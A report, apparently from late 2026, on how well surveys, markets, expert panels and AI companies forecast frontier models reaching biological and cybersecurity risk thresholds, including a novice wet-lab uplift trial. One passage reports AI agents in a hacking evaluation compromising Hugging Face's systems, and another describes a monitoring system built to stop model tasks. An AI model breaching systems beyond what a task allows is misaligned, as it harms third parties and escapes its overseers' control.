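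The Yes resolution therefore shows what OpenAI reported, but not whether ChatGPT agent could really have helped a novice. In the earlier formula, part of the 30% should have covered the chance of a precautionary rating for a model that lacked the ability. Epoch AI treats the outcome as evidence that respondents underestimated models' abilities in biology. That may be true, and the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* made a similar mistake, but a rating that OpenAI called precautionary is weak evidence for it.

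### What the score is worth

The median forecasts have Brier scores of (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 for cybersecurity, (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 for biology and (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 for autonomy. The mean is 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Biology accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total.

The organisers' settlement decisions matter more than that small gap. If they had voided biology, as they planned in May, the mean of the remaining two questions would be 0.141. If they had kept biology as Yes and settled persuasion as No, the mean of all four would be 0.233. Either way, the forecasts would have beaten a constant 50% forecast.

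A score of 0.2575 is also close to what good forecasters should expect on these questions. If the true chances were exactly 60%, 30% and 65%, the expected Brier score on each question would be p(1 − p), which averages 0.226 over the three. The chance of three Yes outcomes would be about 12% (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65) if the events were independent, and could be as high as 30% if they tended to happen together. Three Yes outcomes are therefore not enough reason to call the forecasts bad.

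The events were also far from independent. OpenAI built Deep Research on an early version of o3, which is closely related to o3-mini, and the same Safety Advisory Group reviewed its models' ratings. A general improvement in OpenAI's reasoning models would make Yes more likely on all three questions, and so would more cautious reviewers. Even if the questions were independent, it would take roughly a hundred of them to tell reliably whether events that a forecaster puts at 70% happen 70% of the time or only 60%.

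### The same question on Metaculus

AI Digest also put its questions on Metaculus, where people could keep forecasting after the survey closed. On 8 July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the biology question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), stood at 40% from nine forecasters, with a range of 25% to 65%. An undated copy of the question on Metaculus shows 10%. In a pool this small, one or two people can move the forecast substantially.

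The site also shows a figure of 65%, from a separate copy of the question under *Harvard's AI Safety Student Team* on Metaculus. Ten people had forecast there, and the figure is not a later forecast from the same people who gave the 40%. Metaculus lists the persuasion question in that set as open from 9 to 17 February 2025, so the 65% came about five months before the 40%.

The Harvard group was the closest on biology. It also gave cybersecurity 90%, and its forecast of 81.2% on the hacking benchmark Cybench was off by less than a percentage point. But it forecast 72.5% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. The group expected fast progress almost everywhere, and its forecasts were most accurate where progress was fast.

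The public question stood at only 40% in July, which is odd given that OpenAI had warned in February that its models were close to the High threshold in biology. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*, reported another warning on 19 June. The organisers' May announcement may partly explain the low figure. Nobody earns points on a void question, so forecasters who believed the announcement had little reason to return and raise their forecasts.

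Metaculus and the survey resolved their cybersecurity and autonomy questions Yes. The persuasion question on Metaculus was still unresolved in July 2026, more than six months after its deadline, and showed a 15% chance.

### Benchmark forecasts did better

The respondents were much closer on most of the benchmarks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast three of the same five benchmarks from past trends, so their forecasts can be compared with the survey's. They used a straight line to predict models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, from their release dates. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from those ratings. When they tested six methods on 38 older models, this method came second, with a typical error of about 9.5 percentage points for leading models. The best method needed scores from many benchmarks,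 which were not available for every new model.

They made two forecasts for January 2026 where they had the data. The lower one assumed testers would run models with simple tools, and the higher one assumed they would use the best publicly known set-ups.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score given to respondents | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
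| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering; 1 = expert reference | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 55% | 88% | 54% or 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 55% or 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | | 40.7% |

The survey's combined forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but an announcement made while the survey was open helped the FrontierMath forecasters. OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was far too low before the announcement and slightly too high after it. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the survey and the higher trend forecast were within four points of each other, and both erred in the same direction.

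On RE-Bench, survey respondents clearly forecast better than the trend extrapolation. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, and models reached it by the end of 2025. They had warned that their method might be too conservative because most of their data came from models that predated the new reasoning techniques. Respondents could take those techniques into account, and many had just seen o3.

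The survey's forecast for Cybench was off by 20 points, partly because the organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%. They did not know that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also thought that companies would hesitate to publish a high hacking score because it would invite scrutiny. But Anthropic published a high score for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had reimplemented, as Cotra noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

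The benchmark forecasts were better, but they were also easier to judge. A median of 62% is 20 points below a result of 82%, whereas an event given a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, so one occurrence doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the benchmark result. On Cybench, 70% of the valid ranges contained it, and on the other four benchmarks between 76% and 87% did. The rating questions had no comparable check. Forecasters also had no trend in the ratings to extrapolate, because OpenAI had changed its CBRN rating only once, from Low for GPT-4o to Medium for o1-preview.

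Cotra judged her own forecasts of OpenAI's ratings "fine" and thought she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark progress, the reverse of the group's pattern.

### Why respondents doubted a High rating

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI's review sorts their doubts about biology into groups. Many thought models would struggle to devise truly novel threats, and Epoch AI agrees. But a model could also meet the old definition by giving non-experts enough help with a known weapon, and many respondents doubted that models could do this either.

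OpenAI had given them grounds for this second doubt in the o1-preview system card, where it explained that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to make one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills. If practical skill is the obstacle, better answers to written questions might not change the rating for years. But *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an October 2024 forum post, objected that OpenAI's finding about trained experts could not show whether the model also helped novices. On that view, High was closer than the Medium rating suggested, and a forecaster who took it seriously would have given a probability above 30%.

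Other respondents expected OpenAI to hold back a High rating because it would be inconvenient. In its review, Epoch AI gives this reason little weight because it would apply equally to the other risk categories. But it seems to apply less to cybersecurity and autonomy, which only had to move from Low to Medium, and OpenAI could release a Medium model under the 2023 framework. OpenAI could release a model rated High before safeguards only if safeguards brought it down to Medium, so a High rating created work and could delay a product. The medians follow this pattern, with 60% and 65% for the two moves to Medium and 30% and 40% for the two moves to High.

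The respondents were right that a High rating was burdensome, but wrong about what OpenAI would do. The new framework allowed OpenAI to release ChatGPT agent with the required safeguards in place, and it accepted that burden before it had proof of danger.

Mowshowitz's market on the same thresholds does not depend on such decisions. In Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*, he promised to pick a winner once he was at least 90% sure that a model from any company had the ability described in OpenAI's December 2023 text. The market was still open in April 2026, nine months after ChatGPT agent's release. Its 47 traders gave only a 17% chance to the novice-weapons threshold, 23% to the one for research that would help a model improve itself, and 15% to no known crossing by 2030.

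## Expert forecasts of biological capability

AI Digest's respondents were mostly people who follow AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels on subjects such as nuclear risk, put its biology questions to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. About three in five of the experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

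Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked respondents for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also asked how that chance would change in 13 scenarios, each with AI having shown a particular ability by early 2026. Respondents also estimated when AI would reach those abilities. The questions did not cover company announcements.

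### The Virology Capabilities Test

One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting difficult laboratory procedures. Virologists mostly learn this in the lab, so a high score is better evidence of practical knowledge than one on a textbook exam. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The survey required the AI to match the best of five teams of virologists, a higher standard than the average expert.

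The median respondent expected AI to match the top team on the test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, scoring 43.8% and beating 94% of the individual experts.

The respondents were at a disadvantage because, according to a TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh, they did not know that researchers were already running the test on AI models. But OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, the month the survey began, so the panel was wrong by about five years about what a model that already existed in some form could do.

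### From 0.3% to 1.5%

The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Superforecasters' estimates rose much less, from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to *AI and Biological Risk*.

The experts' 1.5% is not a direct estimate of today's risk, even though o3 has met the condition. Experts who expected this result after 2030 had to imagine it in early 2026, in a world where AI in general had moved much faster than they thought it would, and part of the extra risk comes from that faster progress. The estimate also depends on how well a written test predicts what people can do in a laboratory, and the experts' answers on this seem unreliable. They gave a lower risk, 1.25%, for a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, which should be more alarming than a test result.

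The institute surveyed a second panel in the second half of 2025, after o3's result. The panel's median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two panels had different mixes of people, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of the fivefold jump.

The experts also thought that safeguards would undo most of the increase. Their estimate for the influenza scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. When an AI company turns on its strongest safeguards, it provides only the jailbreak protection.

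### A trial with 153 beginners

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested whether AI's written answers help novices do laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), it recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

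Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

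Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, one or two more could have reversed the order, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including a warm-up and a measurement exercise, in one statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The share of participants who reached a given stage was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still the best guess.

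### What the forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* what the institute's second panel predicted before seeing the results. Each ratio below is one median divided by the other, so it is only a rough guide to what a typical respondent believed.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
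| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Every group overestimated how many people would succeed with AI. The full panel predicted a 27% success rate, which would have meant 21 people, but only four succeeded. Even the superforecasters' 16% was much too high. If that had been the true rate, four or fewer people would succeed in only about one trial in 280.

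Superforecasters did better mainly because their forecast for beginners without AI was more accurate. They predicted that 8% of the internet-only group, or about six people, would succeed, and five did. The virologists predicted 30%, or about 23 people. The main measure required success on three tasks in a row. If the tasks were independent, a 30% chance of completing all three would require about a 67% chance on each, while an 8% chance would require about 43%. Only 12% of the internet-only group produced the virus, and 18% completed the DNA task.

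Virologists probably overrated beginners because virologists do these tasks every day. The people who planned the trial made the same kind of mistake, despite consulting experts and running a pilot. Hong and colleagues also note that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies, and superforecasters may have allowed for this.

The virologists' forecast of the relative effect of AI, though, was close to the statistical model's estimate. Their medians imply that AI would multiply success by 1.3, and the model's estimate for the three core tasks is 1.32. The superforecasters' ratio of 2.0 is further from that estimate but within its range of 0.69 to 2.35.

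The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. Parry and colleagues found that it held in more than 75% of random resamples of the respondents, but none of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level. Of the 15 most accurate respondents, ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts.

After learning the results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. These are small increases from the 5.2% who succeeded in the original trial, and the first panel's error on the virology test is a reason to doubt them. Active Site intends to repeat the trial.

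### Why the errors point in opposite directions

The first panel expected AI to pass a virology test years later than it did, and the second expected AI to help beginners in the laboratory more than it seems to have. Both mistakes could come from assuming that only an AI able to guide real laboratory work could beat virologists on a test. Someone who assumes this will expect AI to take a long time to beat them and, once it has, will expect beginners who use AI to do well in the laboratory.

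In the trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and beginners may lack the knowledge to notice. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The superforecasters in the first survey had already treated the two differently. Their risk estimate of 0.38% less than doubled given the test result, but rose to 3% in a scenario that included AI helping a tenth of non-experts make influenza virus. The experts' estimates for the two cases were closer, at 1.5% and 2.3%.

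The trial could still understate the danger. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. Real attackers might have more time and better models. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models and whose staff helped run the trial, warned against using such trials as the only basis for judging risk.

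Tests matter more than trials like this one for predicting what companies will declare. According to METR, four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is enough time for written tests and short exercises. When models did worse than experts on these tests, companies could use the results to argue that a model was safe, but models now beat experts on most of them.

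Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, part of the reason the company activated ASL-3 safeguards, was one of these shorter exercises. It measured how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People without the model scored 25%, so the reported 2.53-fold uplift means those with it scored about 63%. Anthropic had set a fivefold uplift as the sign of significant risk. But a score of 25% can rise at most fourfold on a scale that ends at 100%, so either the scale went higher or no model could have reached the threshold. Epoch AI raised this objection and also noted that Anthropic had not clearly stated how skilled the participants were.

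Active Site's beginners could use the same model, and the best estimate of their gain was 1.4-fold. The two figures measure different things, but someone who had seen only Anthropic's figure would have expected the model to help much more in the laboratory.

### From task length to a date

*AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, used this kind of evidence to forecast dates. According to the article, AI could already help experts with known weapons. Its median dates were late 2025 for AI helping novices with known weapons, late 2026 for helping experts develop new ones, and early 2028 for helping novices develop new ones.

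The author based the novice date on how close companies thought their models were to the ability. The evidence included the companies' hedged statements about Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, and OpenAI's remark in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of it. The author concluded that AI did not yet have the ability but was at most a few months away.

For expert uplift there were few tests to work from, so the author used a measure from software engineering. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. The calculation went as follows:

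1. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.
2. The horizon had doubled about every four months since 2024. Reaching eight hours takes roughly two doublings, or eight months, which gives April 2026.
3. A model that succeeds 80% of the time can handle tasks only about a quarter as long. To do eight-hour tasks that reliably, it needs a 50% horizon of 32 hours, which takes two more doublings and gives December 2026.
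4. An AI that reliably completes tasks that take experts eight hours could help experts to develop new biological threats, so the date is late 2026.

The arithmetic in the first three steps is correct. Without rounding, going from 137 minutes to 32 hours takes 3.8 doublings, or about 15 months, which gives November 2026. But the date depends heavily on the pace, and would move to July 2027 if the horizon doubled every six months instead of every four.

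The fourth step has almost no support, because there is no evidence that expert help with new weapons begins at a time horizon of eight hours, the length of a working day. If the threshold were a 40-hour week, the same trend would give August 2027, and if it were one hour, November 2025. Software is also an unusually favourable case, because a programmer can run a program and see within seconds whether it works, while a biologist may wait days for an experiment. The author called the time horizon "at best" a very weak proxy for biological ability and described the date as highly uncertain.

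Anthropic's exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 partly tests the idea. Graders estimated that matching the reports without the model would take 15 working days. That is far longer than eight hours, though the measure differs from METR's because people worked alongside the model throughout. Anthropic still did not declare that the model had crossed its threshold for novel weapons. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a small variation on existing work was. If judgement is what holds models back, the length of the tasks they can complete is a poor guide to when they will cross the threshold. thezvi doubted that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

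### The dates against the declarations

| Ability | Newsletter's median date | Company statements by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help experts with known weapons | Already reached | OpenAI, April 2025: o3 and o4-mini can help experts with planning |
| Help novices with known weapons | Late 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards as a precaution in May and July 2025; Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had the ability in September 2026; Google had reached no critical level by July 2026 |
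| Help experts develop new weapons | Late 2026 | None of the three has declared it |
| Help novices develop new weapons | Early 2028 | None |

Whether the newsletter's novice date of late 2025 was right depends on which company and which kind of statement counts. The precautionary safeguards came before that date. But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic still only treated the model as having the ability. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model "has" it.

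Google DeepMind, by contrast, had not yet reached a critical capability level as of July 2026, according to Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, whom Axios quoted in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). In August 2025, Google's review of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had found that the model may have reached the early-warning alert for Google's first level of weapons uplift, which concerns help for people with few resources, the technology news site The Decoder reported. The companies' positions may differ partly because they estimate harm differently. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

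OpenAI's matching level for expert uplift is Critical, which it had declared only for cybersecurity. Anthropic had not declared that any model through Mythos 5.2 had reached its threshold for novel weapons. But in the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and in September it held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

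Anthropic also acted as though the danger was close. It explained in August that it had launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked because harmful requests can look like ordinary research. The public version of the November model still had strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research could apply for access to the less restricted version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

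No laboratory trial has settled whether these models help experts. In 2026 Anthropic asked trained biologists to write plans for a catastrophic scenario. Their plans scored 0.64 on average with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, but graders did not consider any plan fully viable. METR urged researchers to start piloting laboratory trials with experts. These are harder to run than trials with beginners because experts are hard to recruit and success in novel research is hard to define.

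The late-2026 forecast also depends on a definition that Anthropic has since changed. The newsletter matched it to Anthropic's 2025 threshold, which covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes that already had expert teams, including help that greatly sped up existing work. In June 2026, about six months before the forecast date, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That could reasonably be taken to mean that the model met the 2025 threshold, but under the wording Anthropic adopted in May 2026, the threshold had still not been met in November.

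## Companies' own warnings that a threshold was near

AI companies can test their next model, sometimes months before anyone outside has heard of it, while biologists and newsletter writers have to guess what it will be able to do. Since early 2025, the companies have repeatedly told the public that a threshold was close. These warnings are also forecasts, although the companies gave no numbers or dates.

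### What the policies ask for

Anthropic's 2025 policy made forecasting part of its safety testing. Version 2.2, in effect from May 2025, required a full round of dangerous-capability tests after either a fourfold rise in a model's "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, or six months of progress in fine-tuning and prompting. To keep the model on the lower safeguards, staff had to map the likely ways of misusing it and show that it lacked the necessary skills and that well-equipped users could not draw them out. They also had to forecast how much the model's test results would improve before the next round.

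Anthropic needed the forecasts because a model can become more capable after its tests, as users find better prompts and tools and customers fine-tune it. A model that tested just short of a threshold might pass it months later. If a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit how much further Anthropic trained it before the stronger safeguards were ready. But Anthropic called the forecasts informal and the underlying problems open research questions. The forecasts were also about test scores, so even a perfect one would not have given the date of an announcement.

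Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level to give early warning. An alert is based on tests of an existing model, so it doesn't predict when a model will reach the critical level. The amount of warning depends on how far below the critical level Google sets the threshold and how fast models improve. If a new model is much more capable than the last, it could pass both the alert threshold and the critical level at once.

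OpenAI links certain test scores, which it calls "indicators", to risk levels. When a model reaches or seems to be approaching one of these scores, the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence more closely before deciding on a rating.

### The warnings and what followed

Anthropic gave the most specific warning. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published on 24 February 2025, reported a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved in every area tested, and people using it had done somewhat better on harmless tasks that stood in for weapons work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards 87 days later.

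Anthropic's warning named its next model, so it could have been proved wrong within months. The company's policy required ASL-3 safeguards even for a model that had not been shown to cross the threshold, so by saying "require" it was predicting only that it might be unable to rule out the danger. In May it announced that it could not rule out the danger.

OpenAI gave its first warning a day after Anthropic's, in the system card for Deep Research. It rated the model Medium in all four risk categories but described its models as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It repeated the warning in April, when it released o3. On 18 June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was more definite, saying he expected some "successors" of o3 to reach the High level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).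 In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI said it was already putting safeguards in place while it continued its research, including laboratory studies with novices.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, on 17 July, 142 days after the February warning but only 29 days after the June one. It described the agent as in the same family as o3. Since companies usually finish a model only weeks before releasing it, OpenAI had probably tested some version of the agent by the time Heidecke spoke.

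OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, published on 19 November 2025, that it expected its models to cross its High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) supported this forecast with scores on hacking challenges, which had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI was therefore planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'". A model at that level could break into well-defended systems through unknown flaws or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

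The headline of Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) made OpenAI's planning assumption sound more like a prediction. In the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, also from December, OpenAI rated its next coding model below High and repeated the November warning almost word for word. It released the following model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026, 78 days after the first warning. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, though it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold.

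### OpenAI's Critical rating

By December 2026 OpenAI had declared a Critical capability, its highest level, only in cybersecurity, first for GPT-6 Astra and then for both GPT-6.2 models. It gave 25 days' notice of reaching that level, the shortest lead of these cases. OpenAI reached the "cannot rule out" conclusion on the night of 6 August, after a few days of results, and published it the next day. The model already existed by then, so the warning was closer to a preliminary test result than to a forecast.

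The jump from the previous model helps explain the short notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular set Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser to attack and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, though on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and adapted it to the official release in another 12. Someone who extrapolated from Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, would probably have expected models to reach Critical later.

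| Threshold | Warning | What followed | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 safeguards | 24 February 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025, as a precaution | 87 days |
| OpenAI, High in biology | 25 February 2025; repeated in April and June | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025, as a precaution | 142 days |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | 19 November 2025; repeated in December | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026, as a precaution | 78 days |
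| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | Astra, 1 September 2026, threshold met | 25 days |
| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift | Possible alert, August 2025 | No critical level reached by July 2026 | |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "Much less clear judgment", June 2026 | Not declared by December 2026 | |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology | 3 September 2026 | Not declared by December 2026 | |

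### Warnings without a declaration

Starting from declarations and looking back for warnings makes companies seem like excellent forecasters. The last three rows of the table partly correct for this. A declaration followed four of the seven warnings within five months. The other three had not yet been followed by one, but they gave no deadlines, so they have not been proven wrong. Google's alert is the oldest, and eleven months after it the company still had not reached a critical level.

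OpenAI's open warning is about Critical capability in biology, which involves helping experts to create novel threats. In September OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning to prepare" for crossing that threshold. It had started to develop four detailed scenarios and brought 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders together for a two-day workshop. But its test results gave little sign that the crossing was close:

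| Test | Provisional threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how well variants of a viral shell package | 0.60 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which animal receptors let bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Astra also missed the threshold on a fourth test, about how viruses and bacteria evolve together. Only the protein score rose noticeably, and two more gains of that size would bring it to the threshold. The tests are new, and OpenAI set most of the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so the company may change them. According to thezvi, the GPT-6.2 models made only small net progress on the Critical-level tests. He doubted that they deserved the rating but was "not so confident that they don't".

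In one case, OpenAI gave little public warning before declaring that a model had reached a threshold. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra below High for AI self-improvement. Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, which was below the company's threshold for that test. The system card's section on self-improvement contained no forecast about the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published 75 days later, on 17 November, rated GPT-6.2 Astra High. The company had already prepared by then. Infobae reported that, before widening internal use of the model, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them.

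### Forecast or plan

An accurate warning from a company is weaker evidence of foresight than an accurate forecast from an outsider, because the company helps decide the outcome. Anthropic wrote in its report on the ASL-3 safeguards that, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to add the stronger protections to its next top model "preemptively", even if it had not yet found them necessary. The arrival of ASL-3 then depended much less on how that model, Opus 4, did in its tests.

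Suppose that before this decision there was a 60% chance that the tests would fail to rule out the danger, and so a 60% chance that the next model would come with ASL-3 safeguards. After the decision, the chance might be 95%, allowing for delays or a change of mind. The model would be no more dangerous than before, so a trader who studied only its abilities would have stayed near 60%. Traders could not see the decision itself.

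OpenAI's Critical declaration also seems to have depended partly on the company's schedule. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after AI agents in a hacking evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI declared in a single note that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. If the safeguards had taken another month, OpenAI might well have made the declaration later, even with the same test results.

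The companies' warnings still contain information about capability. The rise from 27% to 76% on OpenAI's hacking challenges was a test result, not the company's choice, and OpenAI later retired the test because models had become too good at it. A warning is most useful when the company publishes such figures with it, because outsiders can then check whether its models are improving. A phrase like "in the near future" is of little use to them, because a company can repeat it with every release until the threshold is reached.

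The first three declarations were also all precautionary, so they don't show that the abilities arrived on time. The clearest case is biology. Eighteen months after the "on the cusp" warning, OpenAI still treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and wrote that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". Astra passed three of the four tests for that level. It scored 56% on virology troubleshooting, where the threshold was 31%, roughly what the top fifth of expert virologists achieve. It failed the test on fixing errors in published laboratory procedures, scoring 41% against a threshold of 54%. Elsewhere in the same system card, OpenAI stated without qualification that Astra "reaches" the High level, so a forecasting question about the ability itself could be settled either way from one document.

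### Did forecasters react?

Too few prices survive to show whether the markets jumped after any of these warnings. Manifold's main ASL-3 market had a price of 75% that probably dates from just before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and the next price that can be dated is 93%, from around the release of Opus 4. It is impossible to tell how much of that rise came from the warning.

The only dated forecast on biology, 40% on Metaculus on 8 July 2025, suggests that the warnings had little effect. OpenAI had by then warned three times, and it gave its High rating nine days later. The organisers planned to void the question, and forecasters had seen only one such warning come true, Anthropic's, less than two months earlier. Even so, nearly six months remained. A forecast of 40% makes sense only if people doubted that OpenAI would follow through, or thought that "successors" meant models more than half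 a year away.

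## Date questions on ASL-4 and other top thresholds

The companies' warnings did not include dates. In June and July 2025, the Risk Threshold Forecasting community on Metaculus asked forecasters to estimate them. Its questions covered the upper thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and nearly all were about when a company would first report that an AI system had reached a given level. The group also posted benchmark questions, such as *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved*, about a model of Claude Opus 4's scale.

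Only six people forecast on Google's machine-learning question, two or three on Anthropic's, and one on each of OpenAI's. The ASL-4 figures below come from a copy of the question on Manifold.

| Threshold | Forecasters | Median date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-4 | 5 (Manifold copy) | About 1 January 2028 | No declaration; Anthropic stopped using the level in February 2026 |
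| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | 3 | 16 October 2027 | Replaced by CB-2, which Anthropic has not declared |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | 2 | 14 August 2027 | Merged into one AI research threshold, declared met in November 2026 |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | 2 | 22 February 2028 | Same |
| OpenAI, High in biology | 1 | 14 April 2026 | 17 July 2025, as a precaution |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology | 1 | 16 August 2027 | Not declared |
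| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | 1 | 20 April 2026 | 5 February 2026, as a precaution |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | 1 | 23 April 2027 | 1 September 2026 |
| Google, machine-learning research: autonomy level 1 | 6 | 11 February 2029 | Not reached |
| Google, machine-learning research: uplift level 1 | 6 | 24 February 2029 | Not reached |
| Google, instrumental reasoning level 1 | 1 | 1 June 2026 | No report by that date |
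| Google, instrumental reasoning level 2 | 1 | 13 August 2027 | No report |

### The dates that have been tested

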